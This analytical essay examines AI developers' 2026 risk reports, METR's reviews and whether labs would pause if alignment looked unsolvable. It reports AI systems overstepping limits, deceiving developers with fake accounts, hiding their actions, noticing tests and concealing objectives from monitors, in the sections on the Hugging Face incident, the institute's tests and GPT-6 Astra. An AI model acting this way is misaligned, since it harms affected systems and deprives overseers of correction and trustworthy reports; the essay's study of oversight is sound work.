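*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed drafts of the report and agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' abilities were limited.

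Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026. The company did not believe that the model had dangerous goals, or that it could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, was fairly mild and found most of the evidence clearly presented. Anthropic later rated the risk from a newer model as very low but higher than before. Earlier versions of that model had been willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases had actively hidden what they did.

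METR was much less satisfied with another argument Anthropic made in February, that there was very little risk of AI causing a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed, up to about 17% of all staff could disagree without making that result very surprising. Anthropic's employees are also not an ideal group to ask, because they work for a company that wants to keep building AI.

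Anthropic responded to the criticism. By 8 May, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public report with changes that METR had already taken into account in a second review.

### The Hugging Face incident and what changed after it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a group rather than as isolated programs that had each gone wrong. Amodei compares them to a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt, and Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that most of the harm in the events leading up to the attack was incidental. For instance, the agents had corrupted part of OpenAI's training process, apparently as a side effect of pursuing something else.

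OpenAI paused some of its training, and in September Pachocki publicly doubted that any lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. The incident can't explain all of this caution, which had begun by June, but the company became noticeably more specific about the weaknesses of its own methods.

Anthropic reviewed its old records and found a similar problem. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a partner's misconfigured test environment had connected it to the open internet. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

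Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models themselves. The faults were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This account is hard to reconcile with the company's letter to Congress, in which it blamed a misconfiguration.

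In January, Amodei did not ask for a slowdown. By mid-September, he was urging every frontier company to act as if it had suffered the Hugging Face attack itself. A company determined to protect a reassuring story is unlikely to have changed its position that much in eight months.

However, Anthropic was slow to find the evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it disclosed a fourth break-in that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering material for METR. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

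In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the fourth break-in. Anthropic didn't know about it when it rated the model's risk as very low in February. The company might have kept that rating even if it had known, since the break-in was far from a catastrophe. But part of its case for low risk is that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, and Mowshowitz points out that nobody noticed any of these incidents until OpenAI's troubles prompted a search. Anthropic may have responded honestly to all the evidence it saw without looking very hard for more.

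### Low risk, but for which reason?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July, including the unreleased Model 2. It argues for eight claims about misalignment. For example, Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, such as the ability to plan something harmful without revealing it in their written reasoning. The company also thinks it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that appears across many situations, but it is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances.

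According to Mowshowitz, these claims together still imply that the risk is very low, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because the incidents had made the company less certain.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

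It may seem not to matter why the risk is low, as long as it is. But the reason determines what will happen with the next model. Anthropic's own argument splits each risk into the chance that a misalignment occurs, the harm it would do and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows how two models can be equally safe today for different reasons:

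| Why the risk is low | Chance the model is misaligned | Chance it could then cause a catastrophe | Chance safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if the second chance rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak | 20% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| The model is well aligned | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

METR's reason for reassurance will stop applying as frontier developers make their models more capable. Low risk from weak models is also no evidence that alignment is solvable in time, so Anthropic could be right about every model it has rated so far and still be wrong about that claim, on which its safety rationale depends.

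The two sides are closer than this may suggest. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is partly that the models are too weak to do much undetected, and the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail without this one. It also acknowledges in the report's limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

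Mowshowitz also objects to Anthropic's argument that eight specific routes to catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, are each unlikely or blockable. He replies that dealing with eight dangers the company has thought of is little evidence about dangers it hasn't. The threat model also concentrates on intentional harm, so it would leave out much of what went wrong at OpenAI.

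XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives more detail on the British institute's test, in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Anthropic has an interest in the first explanation, but neither side seems to have evidence that would settle the question.

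#### How independent METR is

METR's October review was fairly light. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusions.

METR then had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, but a company protecting its lead would also want the same redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret it.

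METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed the same pattern as the October review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8%, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

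Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

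These are good reasons to discount METR's agreement that the risk is low, but not its criticism, since a friendly reviewer would be more likely to soften criticism than to exaggerate it.

### A year or two, or many years

Informed outsiders disagree with Amodei most sharply about his belief that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. In December 2026 he added that this probably requires an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough.

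Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because a risk can be greatly reduced and still not be very low. Greenblatt guesses that a well-executed one-year pause would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%, which is a great reduction by most standards. If every further year halved the risk again, it would be 10% after two years and would take six years to fall below 1%, so Amodei and Lifland would both be right.

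They do conflict once Amodei adds, as he did in November, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Cutting the risk from 40% to below 1% in two years would require removing about 84% of the remaining risk each year. Whether that is realistic depends on several technical questions.

One question is how much studying present models teaches researchers about much more capable ones. Amodei calls present models a gold mine. Hubinger agrees that researchers have learned a lot from them, but suspects that stronger models may go wrong in a different way. Training discards a weak model's imitation of a superintelligent AI because the imitation is poor, but it may reward a stronger model's more competent one. If that persona were misaligned, it would be much better at hiding, and years of correcting today's clumsy misbehaviour might prepare researchers poorly for it.

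Much also depends on whether people can keep checking models that are smarter than they are. Hubinger expects behavioural tests to become less and less reliable. He sees no equally basic reason for interpretability, the study of a model's internals, to get harder with scale, because a more capable model can act better during a test without necessarily being better at not thinking about it. If interpretability works as he hopes, researchers could keep finding and fixing their mistakes, and an extra year would help a great deal.

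Researchers can also practise on *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately made misaligned so that they know what a good test should find. Hubinger thinks this has just become feasible for the danger he fears most, which involves long real-world tasks. Learning whether that danger is real might take only a year or two, but learning how to prevent it could take much longer.

Researchers also differ on how many attempts developers will get at alignment. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Adrià Garriga-Alonso writes that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from it. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to train and progress has been smooth. Hubinger thinks developers may eventually need to align a model in one attempt, using a training process they trust even though they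 can't check the result. Developers could fit several quick rounds of trial and error into two years much more easily than they could develop a science good enough to work the first time.

AI could do much of this safety research faster than people, and Lifland says his estimate already allows for the companies' "nebulous" plans to automate it. He and Amodei presumably disagree about how much anyone could trust the results.

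The dispute also affects how Amodei and Lifland would slow AI down. Amodei would block models that reach dangerous capabilities without corresponding improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which regulators could do without judging whether a model is safe. That is a considerable advantage if METR is right about how weak the current evidence is. However, Lifland concedes that the government will probably have to make some contested judgements anyway.

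Bias could contribute to Amodei's estimate. A delay of a year or two is long enough to make a plan sound responsible and short enough for a leading company to survive, whereas a delay of many years would threaten Anthropic's business. But nobody has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes, and people with no shares in an AI company also disagree widely about this, so financial interest doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

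### Which way the mistakes went

Anthropic made an overconfident case about automated R&D in February, missed one of its four break-ins in July and told Congress that misaligned goals were not to blame. All three mistakes made the company or its models look safer than they were. If these were honest mistakes, equally likely to err in either direction, the chance of all three erring this way would be one in eight. That is suggestive but far from conclusive, and reviewers are also more likely to catch a company being too reassuring than too alarming.

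However, Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed much that made it look worse. According to Mowshowitz, the company admits in the August report that it directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unmonitored agents with few restrictions reach sensitive resources. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would reveal them all.

The companies' claims are so vague that further comparison is difficult. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, considers them too general for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. "Very low" and "low" have no agreed numerical meaning, so outsiders can see that Anthropic's rating rose but not whether it rose enough. She wants evaluators to publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible so that other scientists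 can judge it themselves.

Even the companies' support for slowing down is ambiguous. Amodei proposed it after alarming new evidence, as an honest person would, but Anthropic was also ahead at the time and had the most to gain if every company kept its place. Self-interest explains his competitors' support less well. Karpf, who thinks the industry shouldn't police itself, notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably even though neither was ahead.

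## Whether a developer would stop if alignment looked unsolvable

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The brackets end a sentence in which he argued that stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible, because one company can stop itself even if nobody can stop all the others. But Amodei did not say what evidence would change his mind, who would make that judgment, or how Anthropic would deal with the consequences of stopping.

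### What would make the promise credible

A developer that would really stop if alignment looked unsolvable has less need to believe that it can be solved in time. Its safety rationale would still fail without that belief, but it would have prepared for that. Investors would have known when they bought their shares that the developer might stop, and leaders who concluded that alignment couldn't be solved in time could say so by following a plan they had already published.

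Outsiders would also learn something each time the company continued. The independent assessor imagined earlier would call alignment solvable 90% of the time if it is and 30% of the time if it isn't. If a company builds only while this assessor says yes, a listener who starts at even odds and sees the company continue should put the chance that alignment is solvable at 75%. The company's own assurance justified only 53%. If the company would obey a "no" only half the time, seeing it continue justifies 59%.

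To get this benefit, a company has to state its trigger in advance, precisely enough for others to tell when it has been met. Someone with little stake in the outcome has to judge whether it has, and the company has to be in a position to keep its word. The trigger in Amodei's promise is a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe, and critics suspect those beliefs are biased.

The promise also leaves unclear when Anthropic would stop. Amodei's belief justifies continuing only if alignment is solvable in time, so the company should stop once it expects dangerous capability to arrive before good enough alignment methods. That could happen even while alignment research was going quite well. But Amodei did not say Anthropic would stop at that point, and if it waited for evidence that alignment is impossible even in principle, hardly anything could make it stop.

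### Two promises written in advance

OpenAI made an earlier stopping commitment in its 2018 Charter. It feared that late AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

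This clause is more specific than Amodei's promise, but it concerns racing and would not apply if every project's methods were failing. The timing condition may already hold. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race in September. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause. It could reply that Anthropic isn't close to AGI, isn't ahead, or doesn't count as value-aligned. The Charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI decides whether any of these is true.

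Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, made a more direct commitment. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical account on techtrenches.dev, says the only line that really bound the company was a promise to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. That trigger is much easier to reach than Amodei's, because a company can be confident that alignment is solvable and still find that its safeguards aren't ready for the next model.

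Anthropic dropped the commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The old policy had committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argued that society cares about the total risk, and that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

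Anthropic's policy now separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Some further commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also publishes detailed safety goals and will grade its own progress on them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments.

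The new policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate, AI is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the second condition is close to being met.

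But Anthropic's own plan for that threshold does not include a pause. The company would log and analyse all important AI development, pursue ambitious security projects, systematically assess its models' alignment and publish the findings for outside review. It recommends that any developer at this level "make a strong argument" that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic couldn't make such an argument, its plan would require it to report that, but would not clearly require anything more.

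Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for a company that accepts the weak version of the safety rationale and thinks others will almost certainly build dangerous AI. But no developer will pause if each one waits for the others to pause first.

The reasoning is weaker if alignment is unsolvable, because the safety research a careful developer would give up by stopping is then of little use. In the simple model's nearly hopeless case, stopping lowers the risk as long as the chance that others build anyway is below about 99%. So Anthropic could, without contradicting itself, refuse to promise a pause when its safeguards are merely behind but promise to stop if no safeguards will ever be good enough. The case is less clear if Anthropic expects to solve alignment eventually but too late, because its policy gives it a reason to continue and Amodei's promise may or may not require it to stop.

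*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on what could still make Anthropic pause, compares the company's original policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Ulysses, Anthropic could untie itself, and by July 2026 it had published nine versions of its policy, five of them since February. Some revision was sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew exactly which dangers would come first. But a commitment to stop is fairly weak if the company can rewrite it whenever keeping it looks unwise.

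### What developers actually did in 2026

A developer can *delay* a system by training or releasing it later than planned. It can *decline to release* a finished model but still use it internally or build on it. It can also *cease to build*, which means it stops training more capable models until something changes its mind, and only this would fulfil Amodei's promise.

Delays became fairly common in 2026:

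| Month | Developer | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking | Resumed from an earlier point |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month | Restored flagged environments after fixing them |
| July–August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Largest planned run still on hold on 18 August |
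| August | Anthropic | Paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Had resumed most of this training by 31 August |
| August | OpenAI | Slowed development of GPT-6 Astra | Released it on 3 September |
| September | OpenAI | Cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept the base model for later versions |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Planned to start in January |

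These measures delayed research and product work. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new product features.

Most of the decisions to slow down were improvised. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses as a first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

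The slowdown of GPT-6 Astra was more predictable because OpenAI had written the trigger beforehand. Once it thought the model might have critical hacking abilities, its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model twenty-seven days later, after confirming the critical rating and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), significantly strengthening its protections against harmful hacking. So a written trigger can work, at least when the company knows what the problem is and can fix it in a month.

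#### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

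This is the clearest recorded case of a developer losing a product because of alignment results. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson thinks the company deserves a fair bit of credit. He rejects the suspicion that it was a publicity stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

OpenAI's bar still allowed it to sell a model that misbehaved in testing. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to recognize that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

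OpenAI said it would use GPT-6.1's base model for future versions while it worked on the faults. By 1 December GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The cancellation therefore seems to have led to a better-behaved product within about two months. We can learn less from it about what OpenAI would do with a fault it couldn't fix.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's delay in training its next generation of models is the closest any developer has recently come to acting on the old pause commitment. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Amodei explains that the company decided those models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it waited. Unlike the summer's pauses, the delay was not prompted by an incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would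 postpone the training further if necessary.

Anthropic also delayed alone. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing for investors that it would not do any pacing by itself. The delay shows that it will do at least a little. Anthropic behaved better than its written policy required, but the delay was voluntary, and it could choose not to wait next time.

A commenter under the post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public deception would be egregious and that someone would expose it. Outsiders can't easily check whether a delay like this is real, which is a good reason to want people inside the company who can.

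The six-week delay probably gains very little time. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, so the delayed AI model can benefit from anything learned in the meantime. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to do more if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid AI progress, delaying AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four.

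Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring the delay against a company's lead, while Lifland is measuring how long it postpones the danger. If Anthropic were three months ahead and released its next model six weeks late, it would give up almost half its lead, at least temporarily, and the world would get a few extra days before the danger arrived. A company acting alone therefore gives up much of its lead to gain a few days, so it is unlikely to delay the danger by much.

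#### What has not happened

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has stopped building because it thought alignment was unsolvable. That doesn't show that Anthropic would break its promise, since the company hasn't said it has reached that conclusion. In every case above, the developer expected to fix the problem and carry on. These cases show that developers will make sacrifices, sometimes large ones, to fix problems, but Anthropic's promise is about what it would do if it no longer expected fixes to work.

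Withholding a model is a poor substitute for stopping development, because a company can still use an unreleased model to speed up its own research.

### What stopping would cost

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives an idea of how much money is at stake. Mowshowitz reads it as showing roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion in hand. Fortune reported that a further filing on 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

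The $131 billion would cover about 15% of Anthropic's commitments. At the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion, paying the whole sum would take more than 13 years of revenue. The commitments are now more than 200 times what the company was worth when it first promised to pause in 2023, which was about $4 billion.

A six-week delay leaves Anthropic's business intact, but stopping development of new models would damage it over time. The company could still sell its existing models, use its computing power to run them and perhaps resell any it didn't need. However, competitors would soon have better models, so its income would fall while many of its obligations remained.

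Shareholders would also bear the loss from stopping, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping would cost shareholders $500 billion, while continuing carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the company's entire value of $1 trillion. Their expected loss from continuing is $100 billion, so as investors they would rather continue, however much harm the catastrophe would do to everyone else. Neither liability nor insurance can fully correct this. A company can't pay out more than it has, and Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

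The law would be less of an obstacle to stopping than money. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. They could therefore defend a decision to stop. Investors would also struggle to claim they hadn't been warned of the danger, since Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

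A developer could keep stopping affordable by negotiating the right to cancel computing contracts if it stopped for safety reasons, or by setting aside enough cash to pay its staff for a few years. Suppliers would probably charge extra for the uncertainty. These preparations would be more convincing than a written promise, because the company would have committed money to them before it knew whether it would need them.

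### Who could decide that the time had come

OpenAI already has a rule for stopping on a small scale. If its monitoring finds that an AI has probably breached a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who would continue, as Joseph Aub had wanted for leaded petrol. A similar rule for a company's whole research programme would be much harder to write, and the people applying it would have far more to lose.

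Even at low stakes, insiders can be too quick to dismiss warnings. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, which left the environments in use for longer. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

#### Boards and trusts

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep Anthropic to its mission, seems an obvious body to judge whether the company should stop, but according to Mowshowitz the founders and employees together can overrule it. He says the founders hold a special class of share that lets them largely run the company indefinitely, and that the trust would take control only once enough of them had left. The trust also looks to him like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

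Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could also use what it called a "kill switch" in Anthropic's structure. The final decision on whether to stop may therefore rest with large shareholders. Some of them, such as the founders, may also be the people at the company most willing to stop, but outsiders can't verify that.

OpenAI's structure depends partly on an agreement it made with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic quoted in Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price.

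#### Evaluators and auditors

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun working with, could settle some questions that the public can't, such as whether the training delay was real. They would also make it harder for a developer to hide that its own researchers had lost hope. But they would only report what they found, and somebody else would have to order a halt.

The White House Accord of September 2026 should add external auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to hire them by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before those standards are settled. The companies will hire their own auditors, as most companies do. An audit of controls can also find that a company follows its procedures without showing that the procedures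 would work on a superintelligent system.

#### The government

Jackson thinks it is negligent to leave such decisions to a private company, even if OpenAI acted sensibly over GPT-6.1. He points to the financial incentive to release, OpenAI's repeated failures to secure its models, and the weeks it took to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government power to block training and releases, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

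Amodei wants the government to have that power as well, under a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This would address Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pause commitment, because the government could stop Anthropic's American competitors at the same time. Stopping foreign developers would require a separate agreement.

Whoever decides whether alignment looks unsolvable would need evidence, which may become scarcer. In its filing, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It also noted that the models increasingly perform its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. A commitment to stop only after clear proof of misalignment might therefore never take effect, even if alignment were going badly.

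One remedy is to make a lack of good evidence the trigger for stopping. For instance, a developer could announce that it won't train a model above some level of capability until outside auditors can detect at least nine in ten models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. The test wouldn't prove that alignment was unsolvable or that it had been solved, but people could check the result, and the company's leaders could stop without announcing that they had lost faith in their mission.

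### The lawsuit over slowing down together

Antitrust law complicates any plan that depends on competitors stopping together. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but generally lets a company decide for itself how fast to work. The subscribers would therefore have to show that the leading companies agreed on something, and similar public statements by several executives are not normally enough. A private understanding about training schedules would be much riskier for the companies.

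Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work could proceed without one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law matters a good deal for Anthropic, because the company will follow its strictest recommendations only when it is confident that other developers are doing so. The easiest way to gain that confidence is to talk to them, but those talks could easily become evidence of an agreement. Public reports from outside evaluators could provide some of the same reassurance with less legal risk. A law that slowed every developer would carry even less risk, since companies that merely obey a law aren't conspiring. Without such a law, a company takes the least antitrust risk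 by stopping alone, but Anthropic no longer promises to do that when its safeguards fall behind.
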